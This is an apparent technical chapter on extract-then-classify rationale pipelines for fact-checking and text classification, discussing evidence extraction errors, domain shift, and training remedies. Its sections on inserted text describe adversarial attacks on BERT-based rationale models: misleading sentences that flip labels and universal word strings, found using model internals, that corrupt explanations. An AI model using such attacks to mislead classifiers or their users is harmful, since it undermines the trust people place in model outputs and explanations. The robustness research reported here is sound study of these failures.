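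A rationale can be empty only if the extractor is allowed to select nothing. VeriSci, the pipeline that Wadden and colleagues built for SciFact, selects every sentence whose score exceeds a threshold. If no sentence does, a fixed rule assigns the label "no information" without running the classifier. The reader can see that the system found no evidence, but cannot tell whether it missed any.

Some systems extract extra text to avoid missing evidence. The sentence extractor in *Trialstreamer* finds 97% of the evidence sentences, but only 53% of the sentences it selects are evidence. The designers rely on later stages to discard the rest. Scoring rules can also encourage long extracts. *AmbiFC* (2021) points out that the usual FEVER score rewards a system for including the correct evidence but doesn't penalize extra sentences, which systems can exploit. A system could therefore score well while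 leaving the classifier and the reader to find the useful part.

In the first version of the *Understanding Clinical Trial Reports* task, the system must also identify the treatments and outcomes itself. Given correct evidence sentences and a list of the treatments in the abstract, the system by Nye and colleagues chose the right intervention 75% of the time and the right comparator 70%. The complete system scored only 0.32 F1, although most of its parts did much better when tested on correct inputs. Errors accumulate more here than in evidence inference because a correct direction of effect doesn't count if the system attaches it to the wrong treatment or outcome.

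### Fact-checking with and without the right evidence

Fact-checking systems usually have a label for insufficient evidence. If the extractor misses the evidence for a true claim, a careful classifier should answer "not enough information", which is reasonable given its input but still counts as an error. For claims that do have evidence, better recognition of missing evidence therefore brings P(correct | miss) closer to zero and the product of the two accuracies closer to the pipeline's actual accuracy.

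The first FEVER pipeline retrieved Wikipedia articles, chose sentences by their word overlap with the claim, and passed them to a classifier. Thorne and colleagues trained this classifier to recognize missing evidence by pairing claims labelled "not enough information" with random sentences or sentences from a related article. The pipeline labelled 50.9% of claims correctly, but this fell to 31.9% when a "supported" or "refuted" label counted only if the pipeline had also found all the evidence marked by annotators. More than a third of its correct labels therefore came without complete marked evidence.

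Thorne and colleagues replaced each component in turn with correct annotations and concluded that choosing the sentences was the hardest part. Among the faulty predictions they examined by hand, the pipeline had found no correct evidence in 58%, misclassified the claim despite suitable evidence in 14%, and found evidence that the annotators hadn't marked in 22%. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that the organizers later had annotators check the unmarked evidence that competing systems found, and added the valid evidence to the test set.

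VeriSci was much less likely to give the right label without finding the evidence. *A Paragraph-level Multi-task Learning Model for Scientific Fact-Verification* (2020) reports that, given the correct abstracts from the development set, VeriSci correctly labelled 66.0% of those that contained evidence, and for 62.2% it also found a complete marked rationale. About 6% of its correct labels therefore lacked a complete rationale, compared with perhaps 28% in evidence inference. One likely reason is that its classifier also trained on unhelpful sentences, chosen from abstracts without evidence because they resembled the claim. The claim alone was not very useful either, as a model given no abstract chose the right one of three labels only 44.5% of the time.

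Wadden and colleagues tested VeriSci with and without oracle rationales. These are its F1 scores for labelling abstracts on the test set:

| Source of the rationale | Correct abstracts supplied | System searches for abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| VeriSci's extractor | 74.7 | 47.4 |
| Oracle | 83.3 | 67.2 |

Oracle rationales add 8.6 points when the system already has the correct abstracts and 19.8 when it has to search for them. The larger gain also includes the effect of filtering out abstracts that aren't marked as evidence. When the search returns one of these, the oracle supplies no sentences, so VeriSci's rule gives the correct label, "no information". The 8.6 points are therefore a better estimate of how much errors in choosing sentences lower the score.

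Some errors remain even with oracle rationales, because the classifier may misinterpret the evidence. For example, evidence that rapamycin extends the life span of *Drosophila* supports a claim about fruit flies, but the classifier can make that connection only if it has learned that *Drosophila* are fruit flies. Other evidence requires interpreting a hazard ratio, or inferring that a protein promotes tumours because removing it reduces their growth.

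Modern language models still depend on good evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), replacing retrieved evidence with the correct evidence raised the accuracy of language models by 14 to 22 points. In a further test, a frontier model scored lower with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct label either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* traced the evidence for 293 claims through a system that passes up to eight passages to a 9-billion-parameter language model. The first test used small collections of passages chosen from the annotations, which made the search almost trivial. The model received all the marked evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Even so, its accuracy was 81% on FEVER claims, 74% on a harder version of FEVER, and 65% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims on which always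 answering "refuted" would have scored 66%.

The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. The model had all the marked evidence for 33 of them. It judged that evidence insufficient in 15 cases, and in the other 18 it chose "supported" or "refuted" but automatic checks overruled it. One of these 18 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model received a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them and correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A check found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". A reader who saw only this final label might reasonably blame the search, even though it had found the evidence needed.

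When the researchers switched from the small collections to the full ones, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the two Wikipedia datasets, the drop occurred on claims labelled "not enough information". The small collections often contained nothing about these claims' subjects, while the full Wikipedia usually has something related. Related passages probably led the model to give a definite verdict, so the errors would come mainly from misleading text rather than missing evidence. However, when the researchers reran the system on the same inputs, it changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims, so not every change in a verdict is caused by the evidence.

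### Models that gave up the separation

One response to extraction errors is to let the classifier read the whole text. In *MultiVerS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) trained one model on SciFact and two datasets of claims about COVID-19. The model encodes the claim and the entire abstract together, then uses this shared representation to predict both a label and the rationale sentences. Its training loss is

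L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

where λ sets the weight of the rationale loss. At test time, the model chooses the label first. If the label is "not enough information", it displays no rationale. Otherwise, it displays every sentence with a score above 0.5, or the best one if none reaches that score. A missed sentence can't remove information from the label decision, but the displayed sentences are no longer all that the decision depended on.

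MultiVerS scored 72.5 on SciFact, compared with 68.2 and 69.1 for two earlier systems. These differ from it in many ways, so Wadden and colleagues also built a pipeline from the same language model and training data. A third version trained like MultiVerS but had to predict the label from only its selected sentences at test time. The figures are F1 for labelling abstracts:

| Dataset | Full abstract | Pipeline | Trained on full abstracts, tested on rationales |
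|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | 77.6 | 78.4 | 70.6 |
| COVIDFact | 77.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 |
| SciFact | 72.5 | 70.9 | 60.3 |

With full training data, the matched pipeline is slightly better than MultiVerS on two of the three datasets. Most of MultiVerS's advantage over earlier systems must therefore have come from something other than no longer separating extraction from classification. VerT5erini, a much larger pipeline with 5.6 billion parameters to MultiVerS's 440 million, scored 81.7 on SciFact against MultiVerS's 80.9 when both received the correct abstracts. A later pipeline, *BEVERS* (2023), scored 73.2 for labels on SciFact, just above MultiVerS. On a measure that also requires the right sentences, it scored only 58.1 against MultiVerS's 67.2, so good labels evidently don't require close agreement with the marked evidence.

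Matching the annotated sentences may be too strict a standard for the extractor, since some of its "errors" may be choices that another expert would have made. When two annotators independently judged the same SciFact examples, their agreement was 89.1 F1 on the labels but only 67.4 on the sentences.

To find out why the pipeline did so well, Wadden and colleagues examined 128 SciFact examples. In 82 of them, the marked sentences were enough to justify the label, while the other 46 also required context. The pipeline outscored MultiVerS on the self-contained examples, 90.7 to 84.5, and trailed it only slightly on the context-dependent ones, 70.0 to 72.7.

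Without seeing the context, the pipeline correctly labelled 61% of the context-dependent examples, the same share as MultiVerS. Wadden and colleagues conclude that it had learned to make predictions from insufficient evidence. Some of its training examples paired sentences that needed context with definite labels, which rewarded it for guessing what was missing. The guesses were usually right, but the rationale didn't justify the label.

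When given extracts, the version trained on full abstracts usually answered "not enough information" on the context-dependent examples, so it labelled only 13% of them correctly. Wadden and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, since the sentences were insufficient. But it also labelled only 55% of the self-contained examples correctly, compared with 89% for the pipeline. This suggests that some of its "not enough information" answers were probably due to the unfamiliar form of the input rather than a lack of evidence.

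The full-context design's advantage was clearest when there was little training data. With no examples from SciFact, MultiVerS scored 46.7 and the pipeline 22.5. With examples for 45 claims, they scored 63.3 and 53.0. MultiVerS can learn from abstracts that have a label but no marked evidence, whereas the pipeline needs a rationale for every training example. To train the pipeline on a large set of abstracts without marked evidence, Wadden and colleagues used the sentences most similar to each claim as rationales. When they tested this method on the three datasets with known rationales, the top-ranked sentence was correct less than half the time. The pipeline's extractor therefore learned partly from the wrong sentences, and its classifier partly from labels paired with them.

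## When the input changes: new domains and inserted text

In most of the experiments so far, the test texts came from the same source as the training texts. In use, a pipeline may get reviews of a different product, or a text to which someone has added a misleading sentence. The extractor might then protect the classifier by leaving out text that would confuse it. Or it might add another point of failure, since it has to handle the unfamiliar text first.

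### Inserted sentences

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether extractors protect classifiers from inserted text. They used FEVER, MultiRC, SQuAD (questions answered by a phrase from a passage), beer reviews rated for appearance, and hotel reviews rated for cleanliness. The extractors selected sentences in the first three datasets and single words in the reviews. At test time, Chen and colleagues added random words, an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, or a misleading sentence that left the correct label unchanged. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the misleading sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried."

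Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points, even for models that read the full text, so there was little to shield the classifier from. Misleading sentences did far more damage. The table gives scores before and after the insertion, averaged over insertions at the start and end of the text. They are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest:

| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA | VIB with human rationales |
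|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 | – |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 | – |

VIB and SPECTRA are joint models that learn from the labels alone. VIB samples its mask during training, while SPECTRA computes it without randomness. The last column shows VIB with human rationales as an additional training target. All the models use BERT.

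Chen and colleagues compare the size of the drops, and by that measure VIB and SPECTRA are more robust than the full-text model on every dataset except hotel reviews. But both started with lower scores than the full-text model on FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD, so they had less room to drop. After the insertion, VIB scored clearly higher than the full-text model on FEVER and beer reviews, about the same on MultiRC, and lower on SQuAD and hotel reviews.

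The extractors did not filter out the misleading sentences. When the sentence came first in a FEVER text, VIB selected it 56% of the time, and VIB with human rationales 88%. Random selection would have included it about 40% of the time, since both kept about that share of the sentences. On MultiRC, where they kept 20%, the figures were 36% and 59%. The pipelines still had some protection compared with a full-text model, which always receives the misleading sentence.

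Training on human rationales probably made the extractor more vulnerable. The evidence annotators mark tends to resemble the query, and the misleading sentences did too, so an extractor that has learned to select sentences that resemble the query will select both.

For FEVER, Chen and colleagues also report how often the label was right after each kind of selection:

| Selected by the extractor | VIB: share of texts | VIB: accuracy | With human rationales: share | With human rationales: accuracy |
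|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without the misleading sentence | 32% | 91.1% | 11% | 92.4% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% | 77% | 85.5% |
| Misleading sentence without the evidence | 22% | 73.6% | 12% | 74.1% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% | 0.4% | 68.0% |

For VIB, accuracy was 10 to 13 points lower when the evidence was missing and 4 to 8 points lower when the misleading sentence was present. These comparisons are rough because each row contains different texts, some harder than others. But the second row suggests the classifier is vulnerable too, since it made more mistakes even though it had the evidence.

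The failure on hotel reviews has a different cause. Selecting single words removed the context that made the inserted sentence harmless. When Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence calling the reviewer's car "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so 50% of the time. Across the hotel test, it selected 18% of the inserted words, or about one word of a five-word sentence. If that word is "filthy", nothing in the classifier's input shows that it describes a car. The full-text model receives the whole sentence, which may be why its accuracy fell less.

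The extractor had apparently also learned where evidence tends to appear. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the misleading sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

Chen and colleagues then trained the models to leave out random Wikipedia sentences. After this training, VIB selected the misleading sentence in 9% of FEVER texts instead of 56%, and lost 0.6 points of accuracy instead of 5.2. A full-text model that marks evidence but doesn't depend on it for the label got the same extra training and still lost 13.1 points, down from 14.8. Better selection therefore prevented most of the damage on FEVER. The two models showed no such contrast on MultiRC. *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also reports that rationale models can learn to ignore over 90% of inserted attack tokens.

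Chen and colleagues trained all their pipelines jointly, so how separately trained ones would behave is partly guesswork. Separate training offers no obvious protection against misleading text. A sentence extractor trained on human rationales would probably also favour sentences that resemble the query. If it passes on only one sentence, a misleading sentence that ranks first replaces the evidence entirely. A classifier trained only on marked evidence has also not been trained to ignore misleading text. With FRESH, a sentence that misleads the support model is likely to score highly.

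### Attacks on the rationale alone

An attack can also ruin the explanation without changing the label. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran 200 tests that combined five joint models (including VIB, SPECTRA and a version of Lei and colleagues' model), five datasets, two types of network, training with and without human rationales, and two attack goals. The attacks aimed either to make the extractor drop the words it had selected before or to make it select only the inserted words. The insertions were short strings of mostly unrelated words, the same for every text in a dataset, and finding them required access to the model's internals.

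For SPECTRA on beer reviews, they compared these strings with misleading sentences of the kind that Chen and colleagues used:

| | Word strings | Misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% → 91.1% | 91.1% → 76.9% |
| Agreement with human rationales | 38.6 → 26.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 |
| Inserted words selected | 51% | 15% |
| Originally selected words kept | 58% | 83% |

The two insertions had opposite effects. The misleading sentences barely changed the extractor's agreement with human rationales, but the few inserted words it selected were often enough to change the label. The strings filled the rationale with meaningless words, yet the classifier still gave almost as many correct labels, probably because it still had most of the evidence. The extractor kept 83% of the annotator-marked words it had originally selected.

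Zhang and colleagues calculated the changes in rationales only for texts whose label stayed the same, so these figures leave out texts where the insertion changed both the label and the rationale.

The altered rationale is still faithful but no longer plausible, and a user who reads it might reasonably reject a correct label.

Neither BERT nor training on human rationales prevented these changes. Training a model to keep its labels stable under attack didn't reliably keep its rationales stable, and in one case the rationales became less stable. Strings that worked on one model also affected others, though less strongly.

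These were all joint models whose extractors read the whole text. The sentence extractor in *Evidence Inference 2.0* should be harder to disrupt, because inserted text can outrank other sentences but can't change their scores. FRESH lacks this protection, since an insertion anywhere can change its support model's importance scores.

### Moving to another domain

A change of subject or style can cause problems even when nobody is trying to mislead the model. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained models on one kind of review and tested them on others without retraining. Three datasets, SST, IMDB and Yelp (mostly restaurant reviews), had two labels. The other three, Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, had three labels.

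They compared FRESH with a full-text BERT model, and a joint model called HardKuma with a full-text LSTM, an older type of network that HardKuma also uses. The FRESH figures here are for scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. All figures are macro F1, averaged over five runs:

| Trained on | Tested on | Full text (BERT) | FRESH | Full text (LSTM) | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
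| SST | SST | 90.1 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| SST | IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| SST | Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 91.1 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 82.0 |
| IMDB | SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 47.2 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.9 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 73.3 |

The six datasets allowed 12 moves to a new domain. HardKuma's performance was not significantly different from that of its full-text counterpart in nine of them, and FRESH's was not in five. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that both kinds of pipeline can be used in new domains. But a difference can miss significance just because the results are noisy. HardKuma lost six points from SST to IMDB, which wasn't significant because its runs had a standard deviation of 15 points. From IMDB to Yelp, both LSTM-based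 models scored below 50, worse than chance.

When tested on the domain it was trained on, FRESH scored 2.9 points lower than the full-text model on average. The average gap was 2.7 points in the ten cross-domain tests where the models weren't trained on Yelp, so changing domain lowered FRESH's score no more than the full-text model's. In the two cross-domain tests where they were trained on Yelp, the average gap was 19 points.

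HardKuma also did badly after training on Yelp. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that it had learned too much that was specific to Yelp from a very large training set. In their example, the SST sentence "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", a full-text model trained on Yelp gave most weight to "behavior", while those trained on film reviews focused on "funny". A classifier that received only "behavior" would have little evidence of the sentence's sentiment.

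The length of the extracts may also explain FRESH's collapse. Its classifier was trained on Yelp extracts of about 15 words, but SST extracts have only about three. FRESH lost nothing when it was trained on SST and tested on Yelp's longer extracts. The full-text model trained on Yelp was also tested on much shorter texts, yet it still scored 86.8 on SST. FRESH's confidence differed from its accuracy by 33.5 points on average, compared with 8.5 for the full-text model.

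FRESH's performance in a new domain also depends on the importance scores, and scores that work only slightly worse in the original domain can fail in a new one. With plain attention instead of scaled attention, FRESH scored 6.6 points lower on SST (81.1 against 87.7). When the same models, trained on SST, were tested on IMDB, plain attention scored 29.2 points lower (52.6 against 81.8).

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are of little use for detecting this. Chrysostomou and Aletras measured both for importance scores on full-text models and found that they often rose in a new domain, which would normally suggest more faithful explanations. For a model trained on Yelp, the comprehensiveness of one method, DeepLift, rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. But the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose by the same amounts, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. Deleting any words,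 important or not, probably affected the model's predictions more in the new domains.

They therefore recommend comparing every such score with the score for random words. Even then, a designer can't use these scores to choose an extractor for FRESH, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness had no consistent relationship with FRESH's performance across the 18 combinations of training and test data.

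### Which stage fails first

None of these experiments tests the two stages separately in a new domain. For VeriSci, the fact-checking pipeline for scientific claims, Wadden and colleagues did so in 2020. They trained its extractor and classifier on different data and tested both on SciFact, giving the classifier oracle evidence:

| Training data | Extractor: F1 | Classifier: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
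| FEVER (Wikipedia claims) | 48.4 | 67.6% |
| SciFact | 72.1 | 75.7% |
| FEVER, then SciFact | 69.7 | 81.9% |

Training on FEVER instead of SciFact lowered the extractor's score by 24 points and the classifier's by eight. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the last row also suggests that the classifier's skills transfer better, since training on FEVER before SciFact made the classifier more accurate and the extractor slightly worse. The evidence missed by the FEVER-trained extractor usually contained scientific vocabulary, while the classifier could apply what it had learned about general phrases such as "is associated with".

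Label scores alone can hide the extractor's failure in a new domain. When Wadden and colleagues supplied the correct abstracts, the pipeline trained only on FEVER scored 66.3 F1 on labels, compared with 74.7 for VeriSci. When a label counted only if the pipeline had also found a complete rationale, the scores were 51.8 and 72.7. When the systems had to find the abstracts themselves, the FEVER-trained pipeline scored slightly higher than VeriSci on labels, 48.2 against 47.4, but lower when the rationale was also required, 36.4 against 46.5.

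## Ways to limit the damage, and what each does to the guarantee

Designers can reduce extraction errors, or make the classifier less sensitive to them, while keeping the two stages separate. With most of these remedies, the classifier still receives only the displayed text, though some remedies make that text less informative. The methods that recover the most accuracy classify from the full text, which gives up the guarantee.

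### Passing on more text

An extractor that passes on three sentences instead of one is more likely to include the evidence. On full trial reports, this can't help much, because even perfect extraction would have raised the accuracy of DeYoung and colleagues' pipeline from 77.7% to 84.3%. If two extra sentences supplied the evidence for half of the missed queries (a hypothetical share), accuracy would rise by about 3.3 points, minus whatever the classifier lost because of irrelevant sentences.

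The benefit also depends on how good the extractor already is. In their experiments with images, Dai and Goebel trained joint models of three sizes and varied the share of each image that the extractor kept. The figures are accuracy in percent on the ten-category task:

| Share kept | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.5 | 70.3 | 63.4 |
| 15% | 96.4 | 88.9 | 79.7 |
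| 25% | 96.1 | 93.3 | 87.9 |
| 45% | 96.7 | 96.6 | 93.5 |
| 75% | 98.0 | 97.7 | 96.0 |
| 100% | 98.4 | 98.1 | 96.8 |

Going from 15% to 45% raised the smallest model's accuracy by almost 14 points and the largest model's by 0.3. Extra input seems to compensate for poor selection, so a model that already selects well gains little from it.

The guarantee holds for an extract of any length, but it becomes less informative as the extract grows. If the extract is the whole document, the user learns only that the classifier read the document. A longer extract also takes longer to check and is more likely to include a misleading sentence. If an extracted result mentions only "group B", a rule that adds the sentence defining the group may help more than adding the next two sentences in the ranking. To write such a rule, the designer has to know in advance what kind of context is usually missing.

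### Training the classifier on imperfect rationales

A classifier trained only on human rationales doesn't encounter bad extracts during training. The designer can instead train it on the extractor's selections, ideally with cross-fitting, or mix irrelevant sentences into the human rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly fine-tuned BERT partly on randomly highlighted texts, because their classifier had to handle both fragments and full texts.

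The switch from clean to imperfect inputs can also be gradual. *Reason2Decide* (2025) trains a model to predict a label and then explain it. The model first writes its explanations from the correct label, which is gradually replaced during training with the model's own prediction, the only label it will have at test time. A pipeline could move from human rationales to extracted ones in the same way.

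None of this restores evidence missing from the extract. If the extract is useless, the classifier can do no better than predict from the query alone, which was right 51.5% of the time on trial reports. Training on imperfect rationales can teach it to make that prediction with suitably low confidence, instead of confidently reporting the result for the wrong outcome.

This remedy can also teach the classifier to guess too readily, as happened in Wadden and colleagues' pipeline when the extracted sentences lacked context. The guarantee still holds, but the label depends less on the displayed text. The remedy needs no new annotation, though five-fold cross-fitting requires training five additional extractors.

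### Averaging over several candidates

A pipeline that passes on only the top-ranked sentence discards the extractor's doubts. It could instead keep several candidates, run the classifier on each one separately, and average the results:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | r)

Here p(r | x) is the extractor's probability that candidate r is the right rationale, and p(y | r) is the classifier's probability for label y given that candidate and the query. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extractor slightly prefers the wrong sentence for the proinsulin query:

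| Candidate | Weight | Decreased | No difference | Increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOMA-IR sentence | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Proinsulin sentence | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Proinsulin row of the results table | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | | 0.535 | 0.422 | 0.043 |

The top candidate, the HOMA-IR sentence, would alone give "no significant difference". The average gives the correct label, "significantly decreased", with a score of 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.535, almost all of it from the two proinsulin passages.

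An accurate explanation of this label has to show all three candidates and their weights, because the proinsulin sentence contributes 0.315 of the 0.535 (59%), the table row 37% and the HOMA-IR sentence 4%. The extractor computes the weights from the full report, so it could determine the label through them even if the user saw every word that the classifier received. With weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, for example, the same three candidates would give "no significant difference" a probability of 0.58.

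The weights also have to be reasonable probabilities. Training on only a few negatives inflates every sentence's odds by the same factor. Dividing each sentence's odds by the total for all sentences cancels that factor, but it doesn't correct other errors in the extractor's confidence.

Averaging requires one run of the classifier per candidate, and it can't combine partial evidence. If one sentence gives the result for group B and another states which drug group B took, the classifier never processes them together unless the designer includes the pair as a candidate.

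The formula can also be used in training. If the rationale is always a single sentence, the system can add up the terms for all the sentences in a document, so it doesn't need the noisy sampling that Lei and colleagues used. This requires running the classifier 156 times per query for an average trial report. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* mentions a related method that applies the weights to the classifier's losses on a set of predefined candidates.

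### Declining to answer, or reading the full text

When the evidence looks inadequate, the system can decline to answer. One approach is to abstain whenever the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold. Suppose that a wrong label does w times as much harm as no label. If the label is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, while abstaining has a cost of 1. Answering is therefore better when

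p > 1 − 1/w

In the proinsulin example, the best label has a probability of 0.535. The system should abstain if w = 5, where the threshold is 0.8, and answer if w = 2, where the threshold is 0.5.

This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A classifier trained solely on marked evidence may assign 90% probability to a label when given a sentence about the wrong outcome, and the threshold wouldn't catch the error. A separate label for insufficient evidence can help, and the designer can easily create training examples for it by pairing queries with irrelevant sentences. But an extract that lacks only a qualification is harder to recognize as insufficient than these examples are, and the models tested by Atanasova and colleagues usually missed such gaps.

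If the classifier abstains when the extract doesn't answer the question, the guarantee still holds. The user can check that reason by reading the extract, whereas checking a claim that the whole report doesn't answer the question would mean reading text they haven't seen. Abstaining also means the system gives fewer answers, and some of the lost answers would have been right even though the extractor missed the evidence.

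The system could instead pass uncertain cases to a model that reads the full text, but this helps only where that model is better. In a comparison by Jacovi and Goldberg, FRESH made 90% more errors than a full-text model on SST-2 but no more on MultiRC, so a fallback could help a lot on SST-2 but not on MultiRC.

The guarantee does not hold for any text that triggers a fallback, so the system should tell the user when this happens. These texts are also likely to be the difficult ones, such as mixed reviews, where an explanation would be most useful.

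Whether the other cases keep their guarantee depends on what triggers the fallback. If the trigger is the classifier's low confidence in the extract, two texts with the same extract either both trigger the fallback or neither does, so the guarantee holds for those that the pipeline answers. If the system instead runs both models every time and falls back when they disagree, the pipeline's label is used only when it matches the full-text model's, so the extract never affects the final label.

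### Joint training and interlocking

A designer can train the extractor and classifier separately, then train them jointly on the final label, which gives the extractor feedback that separate training lacks.

Dai and Goebel found that adding joint training to supervision from a larger model helped little on the ten-category images. On a harder task with 20 categories, it lowered the smallest model's loss on development images from 0.929 to 0.784. Part of this drop is to be expected, since joint training is designed to minimise this loss.

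Each model can adapt to the other's mistakes, a problem that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls interlocking. In its example, a text has two sentences, A and B. A is better evidence, but the extractor starts by selecting B, so the classifier learns to use B and remains bad at using A. When the extractor selects A instead, the error rises, so it goes back to B. Unlike a private code, B may be real evidence, but it is weaker than A.

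The paper gives example losses for the four combinations:

| | Classifier fitted to A | Classifier fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects A | 1 | 10 |
| Extractor selects B | 20 | 2 |

The loss is lowest, at 1, when both models use A. If both use B, the loss is 2, and neither model can lower it by switching to A alone. The extractor would raise it to 10 by switching, and the classifier would raise it to 20.

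Now let the extractor select A with probability π. If the two classifiers in the table are the only options, their expected losses are

fitted to A: π · 1 + (1 − π) · 20 = 20 − 19π

fitted to B: π · 10 + (1 − π) · 2 = 2 + 8π

The lines cross at π = 2/3. Below that, the classifier does better by fitting B, and the extractor then does better by selecting A less often. An extractor that starts by selecting A, the better sentence, 60% of the time therefore ends up never selecting it.

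The same reasoning applies to any number of classifiers. For a fixed classifier, the expected loss is a straight line in π. The lowest achievable loss at each π is the lowest of these lines at that point, so its graph can only be straight or curve like an arch. This means the loss is concave in the extractor's selection probabilities, which the paper proves for the general case. A concave loss can have low points at several extremes, where the extractor always makes the same choice, and training may stop at the wrong one.

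Starting with separately trained models doesn't change this shape. One method pre-trains the classifier before joint training, and the paper lists it among those that don't solve the problem. Starting with a good extractor trained on human rationales could still help, because joint training would begin on the right side of the arch, but the wrong low point would remain.

With soft attention, the classifier receives a weighted combination of both sentences, so it keeps learning about both. Under certain conditions the loss is also convex, which means no local minimum is worse than any other. However, the minimum usually gives some weight to both sentences and may give more to the worse one.

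The paper's own method, A2R, combines the two. The extractor produces one set of weights, which serve as attention for one classifier and as selection probabilities for another. Training reduces the errors of both classifiers and the difference between their predictions. At test time, A2R drops the attention-based classifier, so the label again comes from hard selection and the guarantee holds.

In the paper's experiments on two artificial and two real datasets, A2R reduced interlocking and its rationales agreed better with human judgement. It doesn't prevent every training failure, since it apparently gave the same answer to every MultiRC question in the comparison by Chan and colleagues. Joint training also allows the extractor and classifier to develop private codes, so a pipeline that was free of leakage after separate training needs testing again if it is then trained jointly.

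### Sharing supervision

An extractor can learn from the labels without receiving error signals from the final classifier. In *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021) propose ExPred, which jointly trains its first model to mark the rationale and to predict the label from the full text. A second model then predicts the label from the extracted rationale alone.

Learning the label is meant to help the first model recognize evidence. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, measured this benefit in a different design, where one BERT model learned both classification and evidence extraction. Adding classification to the training raised token F1 for the evidence from 42.6 to 45.4 on film reviews and from 39.1 to 41.5 on sentences from news articles that may contain propaganda.

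In many systems that learn several tasks together, the explanation task is useful only in training. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) points out that pipelines also need an explanation at test time. ExPred therefore still depends on good extraction, and its final classifier still receives only the rationale.

But its extractor has learned to predict the label before the classifier does. This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call a "predict-select-predict" chain, the pattern behind dominant selectors. The extractor's selection need not depend on its own predicted label, but both tasks use the same learned information. The guarantee about the classifier's input still holds, but a dominant selector is probably more likely than with an extractor trained only on marked evidence.

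Supervision can also come from a stronger pipeline. In REKD, the method that Dai and Goebel used to improve their smaller models, a student learns from a larger teacher's selections and predictions as well as from the correct labels. Its training loss is

L = αL_joint + (1 − α)L_teacher

L_joint is the ordinary loss for joint training, L_teacher measures how far the student's selections and predictions are from the teacher's, and α was 0.3. The teacher's selection probabilities start out soft, so the student first learns roughly which parts of the input matter. They sharpen during training until they are close to definite choices.

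On IMDB, this raised the accuracy of the two smaller BERT models from 88.1% to 90.6% and from 86.3% to 89.2%, while they selected about the same amount of text. On ten-category images, a teacher raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 14 points, which matched the gain from keeping 45% of each image instead of 15%. Most of that improvement came from having a good teacher, because copying an earlier version of itself raised the same model's accuracy by only about two points.

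REKD needs no human rationales, but it does need a larger teacher model to be trained first, and the student can inherit the teacher's faults. Dai and Goebel argue that imitation makes it harder for a student to develop an arbitrary code, which is plausible if the teacher has none. However, they judge rationales by how accurately a model can classify from them, and a code would also raise that accuracy. They acknowledge that joint systems can learn such codes, and recommend validating the teacher before using it to supervise other models.

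### Choosing the label first

Like MultiVerS, some other systems predict the label from the full text and choose the evidence afterwards, so extraction errors can't change the label. Pruthi and colleagues compare the two orders by writing the joint probability of a label y and evidence e in two ways:

extract first: p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | e)

classify first: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | y, x)

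The first equation holds only if the evidence contains everything in the text that bears on the label. The second always holds, and it also lets texts without marked evidence help train p(y | x).

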